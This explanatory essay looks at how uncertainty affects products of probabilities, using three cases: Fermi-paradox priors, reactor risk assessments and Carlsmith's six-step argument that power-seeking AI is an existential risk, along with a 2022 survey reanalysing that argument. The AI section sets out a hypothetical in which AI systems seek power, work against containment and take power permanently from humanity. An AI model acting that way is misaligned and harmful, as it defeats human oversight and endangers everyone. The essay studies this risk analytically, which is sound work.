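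Sparseness doesn't explain why nobody has settled the galaxy, though. Ten thousand civilizations, any of which could cross it in about ten million years, should have left some trace. So Fodor has a point that the paradox remains open with his inputs. But it is much milder than the original, because his model still gives about a one-in-sixteen chance that N is below 1.

### What life's early start on Earth can show

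Fodor bases his range for f_l partly on Lineweaver and Davis's *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life Is Common…?* (2002), which compares Earth to a lottery winner. Suppose everyone in a group of gamblers has won a daily lottery within 12 days, and one of them, picked at random, won within the first three. Such an early win suggests that the daily chance of winning is probably not tiny. Life on Earth seems to have taken at most about 600 million years to appear once conditions allowed it. By the same reasoning, Lineweaver and Davis conclude with 95% confidence that life begins on more than 13% of planets that are over a billion years old and have the same unknown odds of life beginning as Earth had. They add that this does not necessarily make life common.

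The 13% figure depends heavily on the calculation's prior. Brewer (2008) points out in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* that the calculation assumes a uniform prior for the chance that life begins within a given period. Before any fossil evidence is considered, that prior assigns a 95% probability to the chance being above 5%, and only a one-in-a-million probability to it being below one in a million.

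Brewer also shows why the fossil evidence can't constrain the rate much better. If the expected wait for life is very long, then on the few planets that have observers by now, life's starting date is spread evenly over the planet's past. An expected wait of ten billion years therefore predicts almost the same starting dates as one of 10¹⁰⁰ years. On Brewer's figures, life took 250 million years to start out of an available 4.3 billion, and the best-fitting rate makes that early start only about six times as probable as an arbitrarily slow rate does. This is some evidence that life starts quickly, but it doesn't set a lower limit on the rate.

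The astronomer David Kipping has since made the comparison more careful by allowing for the slow evolution of intelligence. If intelligence usually takes around four billion years, and Earth stays habitable for little more than five, then only planets with an early start ever produce anyone to wonder about it. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, still found odds of at least 2.8 to 1 in favour of a fast origin. For a start as early as Earth's, the minimum odds have a simple form:

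$$\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{slow})}\;\ge\;\frac{T}{2t}$$

Here T is the lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time before the first evidence of life. Microfossils put t at 0.7 billion years, which gives 3.8 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, only 0.2 billion years after the oceans formed. Using that date, Kipping (2025) gets 13 to 1 in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*.

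This is enough to change the 2018 result. The original prior makes fast and slow origins about equally likely. Cutting the weight of the slow ones by a factor of 13 reduces the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to about 15%, and in the observable universe from 38% to about 5%. But Kipping warns that the genetic date may not hold up, and that conditions like Earth's may be rare. The second warning matters because Sandberg and colleagues count almost any rocky planet at the right distance as habitable. If life starts quickly on planets that closely resemble Earth and almost nowhere else, f_l can still be tiny.

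Whitmire, whose argument Baak and Snoek follow, is more optimistic. In *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025), he finds a probability above 0.91 that life starts quickly on Earth-like planets. But he assumes equal prior odds of a fast or slow start, and his method depends on rejecting Carter's selection effect.

In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) split the evidence into three parts: that anybody exists at all, that observers appeared this late in Earth's history, and that life began this early. The existence of observers counts only against rates so low that observers would be unlikely to appear anywhere, roughly those below one divided by the number of suitable sites in the universe. They conclude that life's early start does not rule out the pessimistic possibilities.

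Brewer and colleagues also show that the result depends heavily on the rule for reasoning from one's own existence. Under a rival rule, a person conditions only on the fact that somebody with exactly their memories exists. Starting from log-uniform priors, that person becomes 99.9% sure that life begins on more than one site in a thousand, and could reach this conclusion without ever observing the sky. They take this as a reason to reject the rule.

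### Other priors for the same ignorance

Odds of 13 to 1 matter a great deal to someone who starts at even odds, but hardly at all to someone who starts at a trillion to one against. The physicist Max Tegmark's prior is closer to the second case. He argued in 2014 that we don't know even the order of magnitude of the chance that intelligence arises on a planet, so we should give every order of magnitude equal weight. The observable universe has roughly 10²¹ rocky planets, so we should expect other intelligent life in it only if that chance falls within the top 21 orders of magnitude. If the range extends far below that, we are probably alone.

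Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, objects that the range has no obvious lower limit. Physics allows a limit as low as 10 to the power of −10¹²². The prior chance that aliens exist would then be about 10⁻¹²², and no discovery could overcome it, because a hoax or a hallucination would always be a more likely explanation.

Lacki's alternative starts from the number of conditions that must hold for intelligence to arise. If each has a 50% chance, one condition gives a probability of 1/2, ten give about 1/1,000, and a hundred give about 10⁻³⁰. He is unsure how many conditions there are, so he treats each order of magnitude as equally likely. This amounts to taking the logarithm twice. The table shows what the two priors imply for different floors.

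| Lowest probability allowed | Alone, log-uniform prior | Alone, log-log prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0% | 0% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 30% | 8% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 79% | 28% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 98% | 50% |
| 10 to the power of −1 billion | over 99.99999% | 82% |

The log-log prior is far less sensitive to the floor, but it still needs one. Lacki's best estimate uses the number of possible DNA sequences as long as the human genome, and gives an 18% chance that aliens exist in the observable universe. If only the shapes of proteins matter, the chance rises to 33%. Across all his assumptions, the chance ranges from 1.4% to 47%.

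Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, arrive at a U-shaped prior. They borrow a thought experiment from the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in which a chemist tries to dissolve an unknown compound in a long row of beakers. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any, since an even split would mean that the small differences between beakers happened to straddle the tipping point. To apply this to civilizations, they let λ be the ratio of the rate at which civilizations appear on empty sites to the rate at which existing ones die out. In a steady state, the fraction of occupied sites is

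$$F=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If λ is log-uniform, the density of F is proportional to 1/(F(1−F)), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between, so the cosmos is either nearly empty or nearly full. It doesn't look full of technology, so Kipping and Lewis think that people who expect to find alien signals are betting that F falls in a narrow range between the extremes. They don't extend this pessimism to life in general, because a universe full of microbes would look just like ours. How much probability falls at each end depends on the limits of λ, and Kipping and Lewis see no sensible lower limit.

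### What survives a change of prior

The claim that an empty galaxy should not astonish anyone survives nearly all of this. It requires only a modest probability that N is low, and even Fodor's preferred inputs give 6%. Restoring the full paradox would require establishing high lower bounds for all the uncertain factors. For the origin of life, Brewer suggests that it could help to find life elsewhere or to develop a theory of how life begins that is good enough to calculate the rate.

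The 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe depends heavily on the assumed odds of life beginning. It is the probability that N is below 10⁻¹⁰, a range where there are no data and to which reasonable people can assign almost any probability.

The reassuring conclusion about humanity's future also depends on the model's inputs. In the 2018 model, f_l accounts for over 99% of the variance in the logarithm of N, so a low N suggests that life is rare. With Fodor's inputs, f_l accounts for only 5%, while L, the number of years a civilization stays detectable, accounts for about 61%. Someone who accepted those inputs and then learned that few civilizations are detectable today should mainly suspect that civilizations don't last.

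## Reactor safety studies, where the mean is the standard summary

Nuclear engineers also multiply uncertain factors, but unlike astrobiologists they have data on most of them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recounts in *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of ordinary water-cooled reactors until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Before then, regulators relied on deliberately pessimistic assumptions about certain hypothetical accidents. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee urged the NRC to adopt numerical safety goals. A year later, the committee made its own trial proposal, which included a goal of one large-scale fuel melt per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

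### From a power cut to a damaged core

A reactor risk assessment starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of the plant's outside power supply, and multiplies its yearly frequency by the probabilities that the safety equipment fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year, and the core is damaged if both backup diesel generators then stop running. If each generator has a 1.9% chance of stopping, this route to core damage has a frequency of 0.03 × 0.019 × 0.019, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Engineers call a combination of failures that causes core damage a minimal cut set if every failure in it is necessary. A full model can contain very many of these sets, and adding up their frequencies gives approximately the plant's core damage frequency.

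Analysts give each input a distribution, usually based on operating records. The NRC training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* lists industry-wide figures from 2015. Emergency diesel generators failed on demand 214 times in 75,452 trials, and explosive valves 3 times in 713. Service water pumps failed twice in 16 million hours of running. Analysts use Bayes' rule to combine such counts with what they knew beforehand, and rely on expert judgment where events are too rare to count. The resulting distribution is narrow for the diesel generators and much wider for the valves.

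Monte Carlo simulation then carries these distributions through the model. As Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, point out, this would leave the mean where it was if the uncertainties were all independent. (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

### Why the criteria are means

In Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC explains how it judges a request to change the terms on which it licensed a plant. It would not normally consider a change that raises the core damage frequency by more than 10⁻⁵ a year. For an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the owner must show that the plant's total frequency is below 10⁻⁴. For an increase below 10⁻⁶, the owner doesn't have to calculate the total.

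The NRC writes that "the appropriate numerical measures to use in the initial comparison" with these figures are mean values, meaning the averages of the distributions that the simulation produces. Its stated reason is the way it developed the criteria, which sounds circular without the policy behind it. An NRC staff paper (1999) explains that the agency's safety goals allow for uncertainty implicitly because they refer to the mean of the distribution. Callan (1997), in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, had already asked the commissioners to settle how staff should treat uncertainty, and they approved the staff's approach in March 1998 (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 1998).

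Drouin and colleagues also give reasons for using the mean that don't depend on precedent. They call the use of means "conceptually simple and consistent with classical decisionmaking", and note that the mean partly reflects the uncertainty because it depends on the whole distribution. They admit that any single number discards most of a distribution, but say the median contains less information than the mean. If the highest tenth of the possible core damage frequencies became ten times higher, the mean would rise but the median would not change.

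Means are also convenient because they add. The mean of a plant's total risk is the sum of the mean risks from fires, floods, earthquakes, equipment failures and other sources, which isn't generally true of medians. The NRC adds means when it combines hazards, although it warns that analysts may have studied some hazards less realistically than others.

Drouin and colleagues report that the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles in typical reactor studies. For a lognormal distribution, this corresponds to an error factor (the 95th percentile divided by the median) of about 6 to 16.

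The mean reflects only the uncertainties included in the model. For earthquakes, analysts sometimes assign probabilities to several competing models and average over them. More often they choose one accepted model and test how much the result changes under another. Some influences, such as the quality of a plant's management, have no agreed method of analysis. The NRC therefore treats the boundaries between its categories as approximate, and examines a request more closely the nearer it is to a boundary.

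### One failure rate for several components

In reactor models, the uncertainties about different components often aren't independent. Analysts rarely have separate records for two similar pumps, so they usually estimate one failure rate from the pooled experience of all such pumps and use it for both. If the estimate is too low for one pump, it is too low for the other. The pumps may still fail independently, just as two tosses of a biased coin are independent even when nobody knows the bias. Engineers call this problem the state-of-knowledge correlation, and George Apostolakis and Stan Kaplan described it in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981).

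Write λ for the shared probability of failure. The probability that both components fail is λ², and its mean is

$$E[\lambda^2]=(E[\lambda])^2+\mathrm{Var}(\lambda)$$

When the two factors are the same quantity, their covariance is the variance of that quantity. The variance is positive whenever λ is uncertain, so multiplying the two means gives too low a figure. In this case parameter uncertainty does raise the mean. If two analysts agree on the average failure rate but one is less sure of it, the less certain analyst should assign a higher probability to losing both components.

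Drouin and colleagues use Apostolakis and Kaplan's data in an example where a system fails if two valves both fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 0.0015. Squaring this gives 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, but the true mean failure probability of the system is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, 2.7 times as high. The naive calculation also understates the variance by a factor of about 50.

The gap can be far larger when λ is lognormal. If ln λ has standard deviation σ, the true mean for n components exceeds the naive figure by a factor of

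$$\frac{E[\lambda^n]}{(E[\lambda])^n}=e^{n(n-1)\sigma^2/2}$$

An error factor of 10 corresponds to σ = ln(10)/1.645 = 1.40. The ratio is about 7 for two components, from e^(σ²), and about 357 for three, from e^(3σ²). The table gives the figures for a failure probability with a median of 10⁻⁴ and a 95th percentile of 10⁻³.

| Components that must all fail | Median | Mean, treating rates as independent | Mean, one shared rate | Ratio of means |
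|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 |
| 3 | 10⁻¹² | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 357 |

The median is the same whether or not the components share a rate, so an engineer who looked only at medians would miss the problem. With an error factor of 3 instead of 10, the ratios would be only 1.6 and 3.8.

The factor of 357 depends heavily on the lognormal's upper tail. Half of the three-component mean comes from values of λ above 0.036, which have a probability of about one in 75,000. No realistic set of failure records could confirm the shape of the distribution that far out. *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis* (Deng 2018) gives the example of a pump whose failure rate follows a gamma distribution, which has a thinner upper tail. The rate's 95th percentile is 8.4 times its median, so its error factor is close to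 10. But sharing the rate raises the mean by a factor of only 3 for two pumps and 15 for three, whereas a lognormal with the same error factor would give about 5 and 155. Two analysts could agree on the median and the 95th percentile, and their estimates of the risk of losing three pumps could still differ tenfold.

The correction shrinks with more data. For a gamma distribution, the two-component ratio is 1 + 1/α, where α works roughly like a count of observed failures. In Deng's figures, α is 0.5 for the pump and 2 for a diesel generator, so sharing a rate raises the mean for two generators by only about half. In the earlier example, this would raise the core damage frequency from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year. With 200 observed failures, the correction would be about 0.5%.

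A simulation accounts for a shared rate by drawing one value for it in each run and using that value for every component in the group. Estimating the mean accurately can then take many runs. Deng calculates that a single lognormal input with an error factor of 10 needs about 170,000 runs to give a 90% confidence interval for the mean whose full width is 2% of the mean. An industry guide recommends 25,000 runs, which is adequate for many purposes. But for three components sharing the lognormal rate in the table, there is about a 72% chance that none of the 25,000 runs would draw a λ above 0.036, and those values contribute half the mean.

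Analysts can also lose part of the risk before the simulation begins. To keep a model manageable, software discards cut sets whose estimated frequency falls below a cutoff, such as 10⁻⁹ a year. Suppose the three components in the table must respond to an event that happens once a year. The naive estimate of their joint failure frequency is 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, so the software drops it, although the true mean is nearly seven times the cutoff. The NRC lets owners ignore shared rates only if they show that the effect doesn't matter for the decision, for instance because few of the important accident sequences use the same rate twice.

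### Whether ignorance justifies a distribution

Some risk analysts object to putting distributions on poorly known quantities. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asks what anyone can conclude about the product of A and B when all they know is that A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B between 0.3 and 0.5. He answers that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2, and that nothing more follows. When he put the problem to an internet mailing list for risk analysts, about two-thirds of the 55 who replied gave this interval. Almost a third preferred a probabilistic method, usually a Monte Carlo simulation with a uniform distribution for each number.

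With independent uniform distributions, the simulation gives the product a mean of 0.12 and only about a 1.3% chance of falling in the top tenth of its range, between 0.186 and 0.2. This appears more informative than the interval, but Ferson objects that nothing in the problem justifies concentrating the probability in the middle. For all anyone knows, the product is exactly 0.2. If it represents the failure probability of a safety system with a backup, the simulation could make the system look safer than the evidence warrants.

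Ferson has a similar complaint about assuming independence. In another of his examples, A and B have known lognormal distributions, and the simulation, which assumes they are independent, gives a 6.5% chance that their product exceeds 14. If nobody knows how A and B are related, the chance could be anything from zero to 25%.

Ferson acknowledges that his argument depends on treating probability as the frequency of an event in repeated trials, a view most probability theorists have abandoned. They take a distribution to describe what somebody believes, and the NRC interprets its distributions the same way. Ferson replies that an analyst's beliefs have no place in a public health decision. But a regulator with incomplete data still has to decide whether a plant may run, and choosing a cautious or lenient bound also involves judgment.

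Sergio Guarro, a practising risk analyst, discusses the same example in *Open Conceptual Questions in the Application of Uncertainty Analysis* (2014). He argues that within probability theory nobody can claim complete ignorance about all three of A, B and their product, because once A and B have distributions, the rules of probability determine the distribution of AB. For all three to be uniform, the value of A would have to fix the value of B exactly, and someone who knew that would not be completely ignorant. The peak in the middle therefore follows from the assumptions about A and B, and someone who finds it implausible should reconsider those assumptions.

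This reply shows that the probabilistic answer is consistent, but not that uniform distributions were the right starting point. Guarro's own example, a system that works only if both its components work, shows how much the starting point can matter. Suppose the system fails once in ten tests, because the first component fails. An analyst who starts with a uniform distribution for the failure probability of the whole system gets a mean of 17%, while one who starts with a uniform distribution for the failure probability of each component gets a mean of 24% for the system. The second analyst's distributions seem to express ignorance about the components, but before any tests they already implied a 75% chance that the system would fail.

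Space engineers have met this problem. Guarro reports that predictions built from component data have understated the failure probability of launch vehicles by a factor of ten or more, partly because the components' records came from gentler conditions than a launch. Some analysts now start from the record of whole rockets, for which 1% to 10% per mission is a defensible range of failure probability, and work down to the parts. This is possible only when the whole system has succeeded and failed many times.

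Guarro grants that Ferson has a point about quantities that have one fixed but unknown value, and he regards the question as unsettled. He keeps distributions mainly because the methods that combine them with intervals work for simple systems but not for models as large as a reactor's. Drouin and colleagues likewise say that an interval "will not lend itself to propagation" through a risk assessment. An interval also has no mean to compare with the NRC's criteria.

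Sometimes a decision doesn't depend on the exact distribution. If even the top of the interval is far below the criterion, the NRC accepts a simple bounding analysis. But the upper bound then has to be a real limit. In the three-component example, λ has a 90% chance of lying between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. An analyst who treated those figures as hard bounds would conclude that the chance of losing all three components was at most 10⁻⁹, but the mean of the full distribution is almost seven times higher.

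## A 2022 survey run through Carlsmith's six-step AI risk argument

Reactor engineers can estimate most of their inputs from failure records, but no such records exist for AI systems taking power from humanity, so anyone who estimates that risk by multiplying probabilities has to rely on judgment. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, breaks the risk into six steps and gives each a probability. Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to find out whether he was right.

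Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from power over people. Power helps with almost any goal, so such a system might try to gain power if its goals went wrong. Unlike a leaking reactor, it would then work against the people trying to contain it.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far |
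|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than ones that would not, and still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
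| This is an existential catastrophe, which drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The two steps at 40% lower the product most. On the third step, Carlsmith expects it will be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but he is much less sure how hard it will be to build one that behaves well in the circumstances it actually meets. Testing might expose many problems, and companies would have reasons not to release a system they didn't trust. On the fifth step, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of losing control of the world, and people might still act in time.

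Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the total for disasters that don't fit all six steps. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps.

Carlsmith knew that his estimates were uncertain. Using low-end figures at every step lowered the total to about 1%, and using high-end figures raised it to about 40%. He also sampled each step from a range, which narrowed the spread a little, but he warned that this missed some of the correlations. Setting every step low at once treats the steps as perfectly correlated, while independent sampling seldom draws six low values together, so the right spread probably lies between the two.

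### The survey

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (Froolow, 2022) analyses Carlsmith's argument with the method that Sandberg and colleagues had used on the Fermi paradox. Froolow, a health economist, wrote the essay for a competition in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, offered prizes for arguments that would change its views on AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if anyone invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a human's. It gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans.

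Froolow searched online forums for models that set out every step to catastrophe and put a number on each. He found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, which gave different numbers for much the same steps. He then surveyed readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

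Froolow's questions are conditional on somebody having invented AGI, and they have no deadline. He also added a step to exclude deliberate misuse, because he wanted to isolate the risk from out-of-control AI.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
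| Nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| An AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Overall risk, when asked directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

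Every figure except the products is a geometric mean of odds. The experts were more worried, mainly because they doubted that people could contain an AGI that was already seeking power. Froolow attributes almost all of the gap between the groups to this containment step, but on a logarithmic scale the step accounts for about three-fifths of the gap between the two products. Much of the rest comes from the step about deliberate misuse. Froolow suspects a selection effect, in which people who find AI worrying are more likely to become experts on it.

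Froolow admits the survey had flaws. For instance, respondents disagreed about what "aligned" meant, so a synthetic estimate can combine answers to different questions, much as one for the Drake equation can combine different definitions of a habitable planet. Because log odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, he also changed those answers to 1% and 99%, so an answer of 99.9% counted as more certain than one of 100%.

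A more basic limitation is that he asked for a single number at each step. Some respondents told him their views were more complicated, such as a distribution with two separate peaks. The spread in his simulation therefore comes from disagreement between people and leaves out any doubt they had about their own answers.

### Half the estimates below 3%

Froolow used a spreadsheet to make 5,000 synthetic estimates from the survey, most combining answers from six different people. Their mean was 9.65%, while their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%. About half of the estimates were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more.

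Froolow treats each synthetic estimate as a world we might live in, and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. He compares the route to catastrophe to a series of weighted coin tosses that must all come up heads. One low probability is enough to make the product small, and Froolow thinks people miss this because they expect unexpectedly high and low values to cancel. He therefore thinks the AI risk community has been overestimating the danger by almost a factor of ten.

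His headline figure is 1.6%, but he asks readers not to dwell on it because he thinks the distribution matters more than any average. He imagines a shop that learns that people have 1.97 legs on average and orders its trousers to match. He argues that a funder makes the same mistake by planning for a middling risk if the real risk is probably either low or very high. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up many of AGI's economic benefits to prevent a disaster. In a low-risk world, governments could treat the problem more like natural pandemics, with light precautions and a massive response if something went wrong. He therefore wants funders to spend much more to find out which kind of world this is.

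In the discussion that followed the essay, he gave the example of a house that seems to have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that houses wired by an electrician called Smith have a 50% chance, and all others 1%. The sensible response is to find out who did the wiring. The example works because a fact about the house explains the two figures. It is less clear that a similar fact explains the synthetic estimates. If half of the respondents give a step 1% and half give it 99%, they may disagree about something researchers could discover, or they may just weigh the same evidence differently.

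Froolow thinks that research on containment would reveal most about whether our world is safe or dangerous. He compared the "safe" simulations, with a total risk below 3%, to the "dangerous" ones, above 35%, and looked for steps where their values differed. He found that almost no dangerous simulation has a low probability of alignment being hard, so learning that this probability was 20% would make him fairly confident that the world was safe. This finding follows from multiplying the steps together, because a total above 35% requires every step to be above 35%. A step at 20% rules out the dangerous group, but the total could still be anywhere up to 20%, far above the 3% limit for the safe group.

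Froolow also does not regard 1.6% as a negligible risk. He writes that he would have to think very hard about donating bone marrow to save a stranger if it carried a 1.6% chance of killing him. He expects most AI safety work that was cost-effective before his essay to remain so after it.

### Where the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from

Froolow presents 18.7% as the estimate without uncertainty and 1.6% as the estimate with it, but he also averaged the answers at different points. He got 18.7% by taking the geometric mean of odds at each step and then multiplying, and 1.6% by multiplying first and taking the geometric mean of odds at the end. In the chain of 0.9s and 0.1s, this change of order alone lowered the result by a factor of 21.

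The order of averaging and multiplying matters because the geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to probabilities near 0% or 100%. For answers of 50%, 99% and 99.99%, it is 99%, whereas the ordinary mean is 83%. Several of the survey's steps had answers close to 100%, which raise the average for those steps. After six answers are multiplied together, few of the products are near 100% but many are near zero, and these lower the average.

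The ordinary mean doesn't depend on the order in this way. In reply to a reader, Froolow multiplied the mean answers to the six steps and got 9.74%. The 5,000 synthetic estimates had a mean of 9.65%, and he attributes the small difference to missing answers. Drawing the answers at random therefore barely changed the mean, as the rule for independent factors predicts. The simulation is useful mainly for showing the spread around that mean, including that half of the estimates are below 3%.

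### Froolow's checks

Froolow tested whether his choice of data had produced the result. When he used only the experts' answers, the share of estimates below 3% fell from about half to 35–40%, and the geometric mean of odds was higher than in the main run.

Froolow also tried the probabilities given by Carlsmith and the reviewers. To fit them to the Future Fund's question, he treated the invention of AGI as certain and multiplied the odds of the other steps by 1.5, which brought the overall risk up to the fund's own estimate. He calls this adjustment ad hoc, with no theoretical basis. Again, 35% to 40% of the estimates were below 3%. Without the adjustment, low-risk estimates still far outnumbered high-risk ones.

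Another check had almost no uncertainty. Froolow gave each of Carlsmith's steps 20 possible values, none more than 1% away from the original, and ran the same simulation. The skew disappeared. The results stayed close to what Carlsmith's own figures imply once somebody has invented AGI, which is 7.9%. So the method doesn't produce low estimates out of nothing. (A version with only four steps had somewhat fewer very low estimates, but about the same geometric mean of odds.)

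These checks support Froolow's claim that wide disagreement about the steps of a chain produces many low totals. However, they all drew the answer to each step independently, so they couldn't show how much of the result came from mixing different people's answers.

### Keeping each person's answers together

Froolow lists correlation between the steps among the main weaknesses of his analysis. A reader suggested measuring its effect by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the products with the synthetic ones. If people's answers to different steps were unrelated, the two sets would look alike, apart from chance and missing answers.

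The respondents' own totals have a mean of 17.3%, against 9.65% for the synthetic estimates, so mixing the answers lowered the mean by about 44%. The geometric mean of odds was 2.3% for the respondents' totals and 1.6% for the synthetic estimates. Froolow had already checked the correlations between pairs of steps and found more than he would expect by chance, although he thought them too weak to overturn his conclusion. But weak positive correlations across the 15 pairs of steps can together have a large effect on the product.

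Froolow didn't consider the difference fatal to an analysis concerned with orders of magnitude. That is fair for the geometric mean of odds, but the small change in that figure doesn't show that the answers are nearly independent. When most totals are small, even a strong correlation would barely change it, and the same is true of the plain geometric mean.

The very low answers show how mixing changes the distribution. Ten of the 42 respondents put at least one step below 10%. Five did so once, two twice, two three times and one four times, for 19 low answers in all. If each person's answers stay together, 24% of the totals include a step below 10%. If the answers are independent, at least 37% do, because low answers from the same person can now fall in different totals.

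Carlsmith's reviewers differ in the same way as the survey respondents. Nine of the reviewers whose comments Open Philanthropy published gave a number for all six of his steps. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the third step 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, the two lowest figures in the set, while the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put every step at 75% or higher. If we include Carlsmith and multiply each person's six answers together, the mean of the ten products is 10.6%. If each step's answer were instead drawn independently from the ten people, the mean would be 5.6%, nearly the same proportional drop as in the survey.

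Random mixing discards any pattern in how each person's answers go together. That might be justified if the pattern exists only because some people are gloomy by temperament, since an analyst might want to remove that bias. But people could also be optimistic at several steps for one good reason, such as a belief that early accidents will frighten companies and governments into acting. In that case the steps are linked, and evidence that an optimist was wrong about one of them should reduce our trust in that person's other answers. Mixing loses this information. It also makes the data seem more extensive than they are, because 42 answers to each of six questions allow 5.5 billion combinations, all from the same 42 people.

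### Two forecasters who disagree at every step

Another reader of the essay illustrated the problem with an extreme case. One forecaster gives each of the six steps a 10% chance, and another gives each of them 99%. Multiplying the steps gives 0.1⁶, or one in a million, for the first forecaster and 0.99⁶, or 94%, for the second. Averaging the two results with equal weight gives 47%.

If their answers are instead mixed step by step, each step has a mean of (0.10 + 0.99)/2 = 0.545, and the mean of the product is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%. The product is high only when every step uses the second forecaster's answer, which happens in one of the 64 combinations.

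Both calculations are correct, but they describe different beliefs. The 47% fits the belief that one of the forecasters is right about everything, with no way to tell which. The 2.6% fits the belief that the two are equally likely to be right at each step, independently of the other steps. When two people disagree in the same direction six times in a row, the first belief is usually closer to the truth, because they probably have one large disagreement rather than six unrelated ones.

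The choice of average also matters. The two totals correspond to odds of about 0.000001 and 16. The geometric mean of these odds is 0.004, which is a probability of 0.4%. The table shows these figures beside those from the survey.

| Summary | Two forecasters, answers kept together | Two forecasters, answers mixed | Survey, answers kept together | Survey, answers mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 47% | 2.6% | 17.3% | 9.65% |
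| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Froolow got the 18.7% figure by averaging the odds at each step before multiplying, a procedure that would give 21% for the two forecasters. The same twelve probabilities can therefore give answers from 0.1% to 47%. Froolow replied that 0.4% seemed to him the better summary of the pair, because the size of the first forecaster's very small total hardly affects an ordinary average. People dispute whether his preferred average suits this purpose. The survey's respondents were much less uniform than these two, so mixing cut their mean by a little under half rather than by a factor of 18.

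### A few very low answers

Extreme answers also strongly influence the headline figure. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow removed the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each step, about four at each end, and reran the simulation. The geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

He had trimmed both ends equally, but trimming the low answers mattered far more, since replacing a 1% answer with 10% makes the overall probability ten times as large. The trimmed results still leaned towards low risk, although very low overall probabilities had become much rarer. Froolow acknowledged that he had overlooked this important limitation. After the trimming, only the containment step's answers still differed by a factor of ten or more.

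Trimming can make an estimate worse, because the person with the most extreme answer may also be the best informed. But the survey was open to anyone who read the forums, and a few people may have misread a question or forgotten to assume that the earlier steps had happened. The headline figure more than quadruples when a few extreme answers are removed, so it is weak evidence that the whole community has overestimated the risk.

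A different group of respondents could change the result as much as a different method. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked its superforecasters, people with strong records on shorter-term questions, to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's original six steps. They rated the first three steps more likely than Carlsmith had, but gave the fourth 25%, the fifth 5% and the sixth 40%. Their overall estimate was 1%.

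Froolow's respondents came from three websites whose readers are particularly interested in AI risk, and their answers reflect their views in 2022. Ten of them expected AGI to arrive in 2070 or later. Anyone who wants to use the model now can reuse its arithmetic but needs new probabilities for every step.

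## Why uncertainty changes the chance of an empty galaxy but not of a single catastrophe

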